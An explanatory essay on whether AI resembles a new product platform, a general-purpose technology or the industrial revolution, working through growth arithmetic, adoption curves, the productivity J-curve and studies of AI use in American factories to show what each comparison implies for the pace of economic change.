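# Is AI like the industrial revolution, a general-purpose technology or a new product? What each comparison implies for the pace of change

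## Three comparisons, and how the pace of change is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that would otherwise take human thought, such as translating a letter, writing a program or reading an X-ray. Most current attention goes to large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without help. Economists, technologists and forecasters disagree widely about how much these systems will change the economy and how soon. They cannot observe the outcome yet, so they reason from earlier technologies, and their answer depends heavily on which precedent they choose. The three most discussed precedents are a successful product such as the smartphone, a general-purpose technology such as electricity, and the industrial revolution.

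On the product-scale framing, AI is about as important as a major product or platform. The smartphone gave people internet access wherever they went, made some companies very rich, ruined others, and made new kinds of business possible. Meanwhile, rich economies kept growing at about the same pace as before, or a little slower. The technology analyst Benedict Evans takes this view. He called AI "only the biggest thing since the iPhone" in Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, a podcast interview.

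A general-purpose technology is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts inventions in the sectors that use it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in its standard form in the 1990s. Electricity is the textbook case because, as Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) notes in *AI and the Economy*, most of the benefit of electrification appeared in the industries that bought the power rather than the industry that sold it.

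The comparison with the industrial revolution implies the largest change of the three. Output per person had barely risen for centuries before the industrial revolution, and afterwards people came to expect it to rise. If the comparison holds, AI could change living standards, power and the rate of growth by as much again. AI with effects on this scale is usually called "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016) defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

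These categories overlap, and people who use them often misunderstand one another. Steam power was a general-purpose technology, and it also drove the industrial revolution. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, follows the common practice of counting three industrial revolutions: steam, electricity and information technology. On that count, a "fourth industrial revolution" is just the next general-purpose technology. Karnofsky's colleagues at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had something far bigger in mind when they defined "transformative AI". Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, says most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger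 than anything else on the charts, including the Black Death, the two world wars and the supposed second and third industrial revolutions.

The word "normal" has caused the opposite confusion. Many readers took the title of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, to mean that AI is unimportant. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so it belongs in the general-purpose camp. Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far surpasses human abilities within a few years. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to the essay at length. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that his reply "mostly talks past us". Alexander thought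 it mattered a great deal whether AI can improve itself, but Narayanan and Kapoor had hardly discussed this because they think the slow part of the process lies outside the AI.

The two sides disagree about what causes economic change, so better definitions would not end their dispute. But some of the confusion is avoidable. Each comparison combines a claim about how large the change will be with a claim about how fast it will come, and one can be true when the other is false.

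### Size and speed

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has used the industrial revolution to argue for both speed and patience. In February 2025, in Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, he said that anyone who likens AI to the industrial revolution should expect similar growth, and that the real benchmark was world growth of 10% a year. He repeated the figure soon afterwards and said that 10% "may have been the peak of the Industrial Revolution", according to GeekWire's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has a formula to gauge the long-term success* (2025). Economic historians' estimates for Britain are far lower, at no more than a few per cent a year. Later in 2025, in Patel's second interview, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Nadella argued for patience, saying that growth appeared only after some 70 years of diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible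 users. He hoped that AI might compress 200 years of industrial change into 20.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimates impact and speed separately. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, to have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution and to arrive ten times faster, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported from a public conversation. In The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he described the speed as "a decade instead of a century". Someone could accept one estimate and reject the other, but together they imply an average pace of change a hundred times that of the industrial revolution.

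The table sorts some historical cases by size and speed. Roughly, "fast" means within a decade, and "very large" means the change reached most of the economy.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Very large** | The British industrial revolution; electrification | No case for the world economy |
| **Smaller** | Machine learning in risk prediction | The smartphone; apps such as Threads |

Britain was using steam engines in the late eighteenth century. Kishtainy reports that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found their gains came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam early on were a small part of the economy. Electricity's effect on productivity became clear about 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station opened.

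A technology can also be modest and slow. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend or that an insured driver will make a claim. Most still use simple regression methods that are decades old. Threads, a social network that Meta launched in 2023, was modest but fast. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, it at first grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster, but turned out to be "something of a dud".

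Hassabis's forecast belongs in the remaining cell, for change that is both very large and very fast, which has no historical examples. The nearest is probably the catch-up growth of countries such as South Korea, which industrialised in a few decades rather than a century or more, but they were adopting techniques that other countries had already worked out. The empty cell is only weak evidence against such a change because, as Karnofsky notes, there have been only two transitions of this size, the agricultural and the industrial, and the second was much faster.

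### Output, productivity and two kinds of gain

The standard measure of economic change is the growth of output per person, which is the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. Total output can mislead because it also rises when the population grows. But output per person doesn't measure how the gains are distributed. According to work by Robert Allen that Kishtainy cites, output per worker rose in the early industrial revolution while real wages stagnated, and wages kept pace only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

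Small differences in growth rates compound into very large ones. If output grows at a rate g each year, it doubles after T years, where (1 + g)^T = 2. Solving for T gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

If output grows 2% a year, a typical rate for a rich country, it doubles in about 35 years, or roughly once in a working life. At 10%, Nadella's benchmark, it doubles in 7.3 years. At 30%, a rate no large economy has sustained, it doubles in 2.6 years and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade.

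Output can grow because people work more or because firms buy more machines, and neither need involve better technology. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. A common version writes output Y as

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where K is capital, L is labour, a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital (often about a third), and A is total factor productivity. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and labour by 1%. Capital accounts for a third of 4%, or 1.33 points, and labour for two thirds of 1%, or 0.67. The remaining 1 point is growth in total factor productivity. Since A is a remainder, everything that the statisticians failed to measure ends up in it too, so it is a noisy guide to technical progress. It can also stay flat for years while a new technology spreads. The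 economist Robert Solow made the point in his remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

Much of the argument about AI is about whether it will have a level effect or a growth effect. Suppose an economy grows at 2% a year, and a new technology makes it 10% more productive over ten years. Growth runs at about 3% for the decade and then drops back to 2%. This is a level effect, because the economy stays 10% larger than it would have been but grows no faster than before. With a growth effect, growth rises to 3% and stays there. After ten years, output is again about 10% higher than it would have been, but after fifty years it is 63% higher and the gap is still widening. The two cases are almost impossible to tell apart in the first decade, so a few good years of AI-driven growth would not show which kind of technology AI is.

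A single product normally produces a level effect. The industrial revolution is the clearest example on record of a growth effect. General-purpose technologies are harder to classify, because each may produce only a level effect, spread over decades, while a succession of them keeps the growth rate up.

The size of a level effect depends on how much work the technology is used for and how much it improves that work. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Most of them used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. At both ends of the range, the gain is a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that AI raised output by about 25% in the hours when people used it. Use has grown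 in the two years since the survey, but a large benefit per hour still adds little to the economy if people use AI for few of their work hours.

### From invention to adaptation

A technology shows up in productivity figures at the end of a long process. Narayanan and Kapoor split that process into four stages, adapting an older theory of how innovations spread. The table draws on their essay and on the slides of Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*.

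| Stage | What happens | Example in AI | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | Firms turn methods into products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Systems that are capable but unreliable |
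| Diffusion | People and firms take up the products and learn to use them | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys of use | Learning time and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Firms, industries and laws reorganise around the technology | Software that developers tailor to each team or person | Economic indicators | Organisational structure, law and custom |

In a conversation that O'Reilly summarised, Narayanan argued that adaptation takes longest because whole industries, and sometimes the law, have to change. He gave the example of business software, where a firm now writes one program and thousands of clients fit their work around it. If AI makes programming cheap enough, developers could write a separate version for each client, but he expects that change to take decades, almost regardless of how quickly the models improve.

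The four stages explain some of the disagreements about how fast AI is moving. Someone looking at benchmark scores may see very rapid change while someone looking at productivity data sees very little. Both can be right, because they are measuring opposite ends of the process.

However, the scheme places the benefits and risks of AI near the end, when people deploy it, which assumes that AI has to spread through society before it matters. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research expects a large effect much earlier, inside a handful of laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this feedback loop would escape the later bottlenecks, though they concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

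### The adoption curve

Diffusion tends to follow an S-shape. A few enthusiasts take up a technology, then the majority follow quickly, and the last holdouts come round slowly or never. The simplest formula for this is the logistic curve:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology by time t. The midpoint, t0, is when half of them have adopted it and adoption is fastest. The steepness, k, sets the pace. Adoption takes about 4.4/k years to rise from 10% to 90% of eventual users, which is ten years if k is 0.44 and forty if k is 0.11.

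Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth at rate k. Early figures can therefore give a fair idea of the current pace, but almost no indication of where adoption will level off. The formula also assumes a fixed pool of eventual users, which is doubtful for a technology that keeps acquiring new uses. And it treats all adopters alike, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as much as someone who works with it all day.

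The curve also shows how the size of a technology's effect and the speed of its spread combine to raise growth. If full adoption would raise output by a share b, and users gain as soon as they adopt, the technology adds roughly b × k/4 to annual growth at the midpoint, and less before and after. With b at 10%, a ten-year spread adds about 1.1 percentage points to growth in the peak year, while a forty-year spread adds at most about 0.3. The total gain is the same in both cases, but statisticians could easily miss the slower one among the economy's ordinary ups and downs.

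Real technologies usually take longer to bring benefits than this calculation suggests, because users rarely gain as soon as they adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing the economic historian Paul David, write that factory owners saw little improvement when they first installed electric motors. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factories around the production line, and by then many had owned the motors for years.

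## AI as a product or platform shift

Benedict Evans is the clearest advocate of the smallest comparison. A former stock analyst who covered mobile phone companies, he spent six years at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and now works independently, publishing long slide presentations about the direction of technology. *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, the Lenny's Newsletter page for a 2026 podcast interview, summarizes his most controversial opinion as the view that AI matters as much as the internet or the smartphone did, but no more.

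Evans told Farnam Street he is a centrist on AI. He doesn't think it is a fad, but he contrasted his view with those of people who liken it to computing, electricity or the industrial revolution. He expects companies to build their new products around AI for 10 or 15 years and then move on to something else. By then, he said, AI will "just be software".

### A new platform every 10 to 15 years

Evans's main argument is historical. A platform is a computing system on which other companies build their products. *AI eats the world* (2025) lists five: mainframes (the large shared computers of the early industry), personal computers, the web, smartphones and now generative AI. Each time the platform changes, investment and new companies move to the new one, and the old leaders can lose their position. Microsoft dominated the PC era, but Evans thinks it became irrelevant once smartphones were the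 centre of the industry. Early leaders on a new platform often fail too. He points out that the first company into PCs, web browsers, search, social networks or smartphones was not the eventual winner.

The dates fit the pattern fairly well. Dubach's *Is AI Really Eating the World?* starts the mainframe era in the 1960s. IBM launched its PC in 1981, the web reached the general public in the mid-1990s, Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, so the last three gaps are all around 12 to 15 years. But four transitions make a small sample, and counting cloud computing or social networks as platforms would change the interval. More importantly, the pattern is about when technology companies change what they build, and is no reason to expect the next platform to be about as important as the last one.

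Evans has also become slightly less definite about the timing. In Tech in Asia's *An Expert View on AI* (2026), he said that AI would be the centre of the industry for 10 to 15 years, "maybe much more than that".

### What should happen if Evans is right

Evans expects most of the value within the technology industry to go to companies that build products on top of AI models, rather than to the laboratories that train them. He argued in Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026) that the models are basically commodities. Most people who use ChatGPT open it once or twice a week and don't notice how its model differs from a rival's. He also sees no network effects, which make a social network more useful to its members as others join.

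Evans sees the mobile phone network as the closest precedent. According to Podcast Digest's *The most rational take on AI you’ll hear this year* (2026), he said that people use 1,500 to 2,000 times as much mobile data as in 2010, while operators' share prices are about where they were 25 years ago. So when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talks about selling intelligence on a meter like electricity, Evans replies that utilities have thin margins.

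He may well be right about the profits, but profits are weak evidence of the size of the economic change. Electricity companies became utilities too, and electrification still transformed the industries that bought their power. If anything, cheap and interchangeable models should make it easier for other industries to adopt AI. The commodity argument is a reason to be careful about buying shares in an AI laboratory, but it doesn't show that AI is only a product or platform shift.

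Evans expects very uneven effects outside the technology industry. In the next edition of his slides, *AI eats the world* (2026), he compares Uber's effect on New York taxis with Airbnb's effect on American hotels, and comments that software sometimes eats the world and "sometimes it only nibbles". The effects on jobs vary too. Otis introduced an automatic elevator in 1950 that replaced the attendant with a button. In auditing, software changed the work but did not reduce the number of workers. A retired accountant told Evans that auditors in the 1980s checked the payments between a company's subsidiaries, perhaps 75 of them, by laying sheets of graph paper along two sides of an empty room and spending three months filling in the floor. Software has changed that work completely, but Evans told Stratechery that there are more auditors now than there were then. He told Tech in Asia that each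 wave of technology painfully destroys jobs and companies but leaves total employment unchanged in the end.

Evans also expects the process to be slow. People start by using a new technology to do old things. Flickr, a photo-sharing website, made a phone app. Instagram came later and suited the phone much better, and Snapchat came later still and made real use of both the camera and the touch screen. Large companies are slower than consumers. According to Podcast Digest, Evans reckons that selling them software takes 18 months "if you're lucky". His 2025 slides include a Goldman Sachs survey in which companies ran only about 30% of their computing work in the public cloud, almost two decades after Amazon began renting out computers over the internet.

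Evans often says that AI is where the internet was in 1997. If so, it will take a long time to spread through the rest of the economy. Nearly thirty years later, online shops take only about 30% of American retail sales, excluding petrol and groceries. In the 2025 slides, he allows "20 years more deployment" just for automating the obvious tasks. That is longer than the life of a platform, so the technology industry could move on to something else while hospitals, insurers and local governments are still installing AI.

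Eventually everyone who wants the technology has it. Evans watched this happen to the mobile operators he covered as a young analyst. In The Network State Podcast's *Benedict Evans on decades of disruption* (2025), he recalled that they were exciting while they were setting out to connect everybody in the world, "and then they did". The operators then became utilities.

### What a one-off gain does to growth

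Saturation gives the platform view a distinctive economic signature. Suppose that AI eventually makes the economy 5% more productive than it would otherwise have been, and that the gain arrives evenly over ten years. The figure is only an illustration. The extra growth each year, x, has to satisfy

(1 + x)^10 = 1.05

which gives x = 0.49%, or about half a percentage point. This is a level effect, so growth of 2% a year rises to 2.5% for a decade and then drops back. The lasting 5% is worth about two and a half years of normal growth. If the same gain takes twenty years to arrive, as Evans's remark about deployment suggests it might, the addition is only a quarter of a point a year.

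Even this probably overstates the change anyone would notice. The half point is measured against a world with no AI and nothing in its place, but the 2% growth of recent decades already includes whatever PCs, the web and smartphones contributed. If each platform was worth 5% and a new one came along every twelve and a half years, platforms supplied about 0.4 points of growth a year on average, and everything else about 1.6. AI as the next platform would then keep growth at around 2% instead of letting it sink towards 1.6%. An economist who compared the 2030s with the 2010s might see no acceleration, even if AI had the full effect Evans expects.

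This makes the platform view hard to test early on, because someone who thinks AI is overrated would predict much the same figures.

### Nobody knows the limits of next year's models

Evans himself raised the biggest problem for his view. In the 2025 slides, he wrote that with PCs, the web and smartphones "we knew the physical limits of what could happen next year", but that we don't know how much better large language models could get. He put a question mark over generative AI in his list of platforms and asked whether it was another platform shift "or more".

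The difference matters because the limits of a product also limit its economic effect. A phone engineer in 2008 could not have predicted which apps would succeed, but she knew roughly what next year's battery, screen and radio could do. No improvement to those parts would have let a phone do an accountant's job. The formula for the adoption curve relied on the same kind of limit, because the gain from full adoption, b, was fixed and only the pace was uncertain.

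If the models keep improving while people are still adopting them, the eventual gain rises. Suppose it rises from 5% to 20% and still arrives within ten years. AI then adds 1.8 percentage points a year to growth instead of 0.5. If the models keep improving after everyone has adopted them, the gain can keep growing too. As long as it does, the growth figures look the same as if AI had permanently raised the growth rate.

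Evans's own material contains some evidence that AI's limits are moving quickly. In July 2025 he told The Network State Podcast that, as a rule of thumb, a model could do a task you could explain to an intern in 10 or 20 seconds, but probably not one that needed a half-hour meeting to plan. Ten months later his slides quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying that one or two people were now building in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months. Zuckerberg has a large financial stake in AI, and he was describing people working with AI rather than AI working alone. Even so, a claim like this would be surprising if it were made about two successive smartphone models.

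Evans left the slide about unknown limits out of the 2026 edition. He now tells 25-year-olds that all the earlier platforms "looked totally different" too, though he remains uncertain and ends the presentation by telling his audience to "presume radical uncertainty". The comparison is a reasonable warning to people who have lived through only one boom, but it doesn't adequately answer the objection. By Evans's own account, people knew a year ahead what PCs, the web and smartphones could become, so those cases can't tell us much about a technology when nobody knows what it could become.

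He also tells people who expect much more from AI that it would change the world over the next ten years even if the models stopped improving tomorrow. Nobody has to believe the grander forecasts, then, to think AI is "a giant deal", as Podcast Digest quotes him. Most of his opponents would agree, but they disagree with him about how large the effect could be, and this argument only sets a minimum. He also says that he is interested in what Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks models will do in the next six to twelve months, but not in Amodei's theories about labour markets. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what the models will do after that.

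Evans's best reply is that people confuse tasks with jobs. He told Stratechery that the hard part of making business software has always been noticing that a problem exists, working out the right way to solve it and getting customers to buy the result, rather than writing the code. If coding is 30% of the work, even free and instant code saves at most 30%. The argument works as long as models stay bad at the other 70%. Spreadsheets could take over only an auditor's arithmetic, so the survival of auditors is weak evidence about a technology that might also learn the auditor's judgement. Evans needs a reason to think it won't, which brings back the question of limits.

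### Was the internet just a product?

Whether "only as big as the internet" is a modest claim about AI depends on how big the internet was. Mainframes, PCs, the web and smartphones are all computers or ways of connecting them, so it is odd to treat them as four separate products when they could equally well be four stages of one general-purpose technology, computing.

The smartphone is the hardest of them to dismiss as a mere product because it prompted inventions in other industries, as a general-purpose technology does. Evans told The Network State Podcast that before smartphones, anyone who wanted to put a computer into a machine basically had to use PC parts, which were large, expensive and used a lot of power. Once manufacturers were making well over a billion smartphones a year, anyone could buy the cameras, batteries and Wi-Fi chips off the shelf, and drones and internet-connected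 light bulbs followed.

Evans isn't entirely consistent about where AI fits. He told Farnam Street that "more like computing" was a bigger claim than his own, and *AI Eats the World* (Evans and Torenberg, 2025) likewise contrasts a mere platform shift with something closer to electricity or computing. Yet in the 2026 slides he calls AI "a new general purpose technology". He explains there that conventional software can automate anything people can describe in logical steps, while AI extends automation to tasks with enough training data or tasks where checking the answers is practical on a large scale. That sounds like an addition to computing as a whole rather than a successor to the iPhone.

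The same illustrative 5% per platform shows how much turns on this.

| What AI is | Total gain | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| A stand-alone product | 5%, once | Half a point a year for ten years, then nothing |
| The next stage of computing | 5%, then more from later stages | Growth stays near its recent rate |
| A new technology as big as computing so far | About 22%, from four stages of 5% | 0.3 points a year if it takes 60 years, 1 point if it takes 20 |

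Evans's list of platforms fits the middle row. That would be a much larger claim than "the biggest thing since the iPhone" suggests, because computing has been changing the economy for some sixty years and AI would keep that change going. His description of AI as a new general-purpose technology fits the bottom row better, where the pace matters as much as the size. A second computing revolution spread over sixty years would be hard to see in the growth figures, while the same revolution in twenty years would raise growth from 2% to 3% over that period.

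## AI as a general-purpose technology

Evans's slides call AI "a new general purpose technology", a term economists reserve for a fairly short list of inventions. In *General-Purpose Technologies*, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) wrote that whole eras of growth seem to depend on a few of them, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. Their definition requires wide use, continuing improvement and what they called innovational complementarities. This third condition means that when the technology gets better, research and development in the industries that use it becomes more productive, and those industries' inventions in turn make it worth improving the technology further.

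Factory owners, for example, redesigned their factories around electric motors. Once each machine had its own motor, they could arrange the machines to follow the flow of work instead of crowding the ones that used the most power around a central drive shaft.

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, defend a broader definition, under which a technology with a single use can qualify if that use matters across most of the economy. This definition includes the printing press, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship. The ship was used mostly for transport, but long and risky voyages needed a lot of capital, and merchants developed joint-stock companies and marine insurance to provide it.

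Bekar and colleagues list six characteristics, four of which spell out the 1995 conditions in more detail. The other two are that the technology starts out crude, so nobody can say exactly when it became a general-purpose technology, and that it has no close substitutes. To test for substitutes, they imagine a world without electricity, where semaphore and a fast postal service could replace the telephone but nothing could replace the computer.

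It is less clear whether AI lacks substitutes. If today's language models disappeared, people would go back to writing their own emails and code, more slowly. AI is harder to replace in work that no number of people could do in time, such as checking every card payment for fraud as it happens.

### Why each side waits for the other

The complementarity that makes these technologies valuable also slows their progress, because whoever funds an improvement shares the gains with others. Suppose an AI developer could spend $10 million to make its model more reliable, and the improvement would be worth $14 million in total. If the developer can charge for only $6 million of that and the hospitals and banks that use the model keep the rest, it won't go ahead, even though everyone together would be $4 million better off. Similarly, a hospital that works out how to run a ward around AI creates demand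 for better models and gives other hospitals a method to copy, but it earns nothing from either.

Timing adds to the difficulty, because the hospital's redesign may pay only if the models improve, and improving the models may pay only if hospitals redesign. Say each investment costs 10, and each side gets back 15 if both invest but only 4 if it invests alone. Each gains 5 if both invest, but whoever goes first loses 6 until the other follows, so neither has a reason to start. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that ordinary dealings between the makers and users of a general-purpose technology may produce innovation that is "too little, too late".

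Investors can break the deadlock by paying for one side in advance if they are confident that the users will follow. This is roughly what has happened in the recent AI boom. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reports that spending on data centres and AI chips has risen massively. But this spending deals with only half the problem, because the hospital still has to reorganise its wards.

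The definition therefore implies some delay. If much of the benefit comes from inventions in the industries that use the technology, that part can't arrive before the inventions do. But the definition doesn't determine how long the inventions take, and they could take two years or forty.

### Complementary investment

Complementary investment is the redesign, training, equipment and organisation that a technology needs before it delivers its benefits. Economists call the inventive part of this work "co-invention". *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reviews studies in which the cost of co-invention is the usual explanation for why the benefits of information technology take years to appear.

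Large hospitals that bought electronic medical records, for example, eventually cut their costs, as did hospitals in cities with plenty of health IT workers, but it took them several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby had substantially higher costs and little benefit even six years after adoption. The technology was much the same, but the results depended on whether hospitals could find people who knew how to reorganise a hospital around it.

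The costs of redesign are only part of the explanation. Agrawal and colleagues think economists have neglected another part, which is that different technologies benefit different users. They revisit a study of how 86,879 American workplaces used the internet in 2000. Workplaces in big cities were more likely to use it for complicated jobs, such as running a company's internal planning software, because cities had the experts. But email and web browsing were, if anything, more common in smaller places, where firms had more to gain from cheap contact with distant suppliers and customers. The internet thus spread in two patterns, depending on how much each use demanded of the user.

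AI probably works the same way. Asking a chatbot to tidy a letter is like sending an email, and handing it an insurer's claims department is more like installing the planning software. Timothy Bresnahan argued in 2020 that only information technology companies had gained much productivity from AI. Google, Facebook and Amazon already had the data and could change their processes quickly.

### The productivity J-curve

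A firm can look less productive while it is making complementary investments. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper, because measured productivity falls before it rises.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day. It buys an AI system and moves 10 of them to redesigning its processes. The other 90 still make one unit each, so output falls to 90 units. Because the firm still employs 100 people, measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but the accounts don't record it as output or investment. If statisticians valued it at the 10 units of output it displaced, measured productivity would not fall.

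While the ten work on the redesign, the other 90 have to become about 11% more productive (100/90) just to return the measured figure to its starting level. Suppose the redesign takes two years, after which all 100 workers return to production and are 15% more productive than before. Output rises to 115 units a day. The firm lost 10 units a day for two years and now gains 15, so it recovers the lost output after another 16 months. If the redesign fails, the firm goes back to 100 units a day and never recovers the loss.

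Once the redesign starts to raise the firm's output, the error reverses. The statistics include the extra output but not the asset that helps produce it, so they overstate growth in the firm's total factor productivity.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found this J-curve in data on firms from many industries. Agrawal and colleagues summarise the result by saying that measured productivity falls in the first years after firms invest in information technology and rises later. The J-curve is a reasonable explanation for disappointing productivity figures, but a technology that will never raise productivity produces the same early dip, so weak figures aren't evidence that a boom is coming.

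### What happened in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the dip inside manufacturing firms, using survey questions they helped the US Census Bureau design. They studied the AI that factories used before large language models, such as cameras that spot defects and software that helps plan maintenance. Only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

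The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use. After they controlled for many other differences between plants, those that scored one standard deviation higher had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. AI use also led to more half-finished goods on the factory floor, more investment in robots and, in the short term, fewer workers. This looks like real disruption, and McElheran and colleagues think that mismeasurement explains only part of what they found. In the example of the 100 workers, the whole dip came from failing to count the redesign.

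The losses were mostly at older plants, where about half of the loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked before. The researchers describe a car factory from an earlier study, where line workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve the whole process. A new AI system could easily disrupt a routine like that.

Plants choose whether to adopt AI, so simply comparing adopters with non-adopters may mislead. McElheran and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, which isolates differences in AI use that come from an outside factor, in this case whether a lack of AI skills had held the plant back. With this method, they estimated that adopting AI lowered productivity by about 44%. They don't regard that as typical, because it applies only to plants whose adoption depended on the availability of skills, not to digitally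 advanced firms that would have adopted AI anyway. The estimate also assumes that a shortage of AI skills affects productivity only through AI use. A loss this large is hard to believe as a general effect of adoption, but the simpler estimate also showed a loss.

The evidence for the upward part of the J is weaker. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Across firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years in which the sector's employment fell by 1.5%. But these comparisons include only businesses that survived, which makes the recovery look better than it was for adopters as a whole. The data also don't record when each plant first used AI, so researchers can't use them to measure how long the dip lasts.

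Another result suggests that the losses at individual plants overstate the loss to the firms that own them. In the instrumental-variable estimates, plants that used no AI but belonged to firms using it elsewhere had about 40% higher labour productivity. That figure warrants as much caution as the 44% loss.

The researchers have become a little more careful. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" for the J-curve in its abstract. The December 2025 version, still marked preliminary, omits that phrase from its abstract.

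### Does AI qualify?

Economists began testing AI against the definition of a general-purpose technology before the current models existed. In *Could Machine Learning Be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2023) used online job advertisements to compare machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data, with other emerging technologies. They reasoned that employers in many industries should want people who can work with a general-purpose technology, for research as well as routine work. They found that machine learning, together with related data science skills, was a relatively likely candidate, but this result only ranks it against other new technologies. Agrawal and colleagues, who had seen an earlier version of this work, still thought AI might be a new general-purpose technology, an extension of the computing that has been spreading since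 the 1950s, a part of data science, or none of these.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) looked at tasks instead. Their title, *GPTs are GPTs*, plays on the initials that general-purpose technologies share with OpenAI's models. For the tasks that make up most American occupations, human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. The researchers estimated that a language model alone could speed up about 15% of tasks by that much, and that software built on top of such models would raise the share to around half.

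These ratings are judgements about what the models of early 2023 might do, and the researchers did not time anyone at work. The ratings are now out of date as a measure of AI's abilities, but the gap between 15% and a half is still a useful estimate of how much depends on complementary invention. By these figures, more than two thirds of the potential depended on software that had not yet been written.

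Baily and colleagues ask whether generative AI is a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb made work safer and easier to see. It raised the level of productivity, but its boost to growth ended once every workplace had it. The dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, represents general-purpose technologies. Each invention it prompts raises productivity growth temporarily, and because these boosts overlap, growth stays higher for longer. The microscope makes research itself more efficient, so it can keep raising growth through later discoveries.

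The evidence that AI keeps improving is stronger than the evidence that it has the other features of a general-purpose technology. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months up to 2024. The price of a given amount of computing also fell almost sixtyfold between 2007, when a $349 graphics chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and 2024, when a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion. Baily and colleagues focus on such figures because spending more money to get a better model is not a productivity gain.

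The evidence on wide use is less clear. The Census Bureau found that roughly 9% of American firms used AI, while the consultancy McKinsey found 72%. Baily and colleagues argue that the surveys are compatible. The Census Bureau sampled firms of all sizes and asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. McKinsey mostly heard from large companies and counted AI use in any part of the business, such as marketing.

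Baily and colleagues list inventions that generative AI has prompted, including coding assistants, tools that help robots navigate, software that writes up doctors' notes, and a program that helps electricity grid operators balance supply and demand. The list is long and varied, but it doesn't show how much these inventions are worth. Some of the items are older than generative AI, such as the contract-reading software that JPMorgan Chase was using by 2017. More than 80% of the companies using generative AI told McKinsey that it had made no tangible difference to their overall earnings.

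Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a dynamo, meaning a general-purpose technology, and a microscope, meaning a tool that improves research itself. Their evidence for the microscope comes from case studies, patents, what companies tell their investors and what people ask the models about. They expect AI's effect on growth to depend on how quickly firms adopt it, and firms have historically been slow to adopt such technologies. Their conclusion seems right on the whole, but the three conditions for a general-purpose technology are all matters of degree, and they set no threshold for any of them. This makes the conclusion less informative, because it is hard to say what evidence would have led to the opposite one.

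### Is the category any use?

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that general-purpose technologies form a useful category. According to Bekar and colleagues, he argues that the cotton gin arguably changed a great deal despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but changed very little. He also questions whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common for anyone to draw lessons from them as a group.

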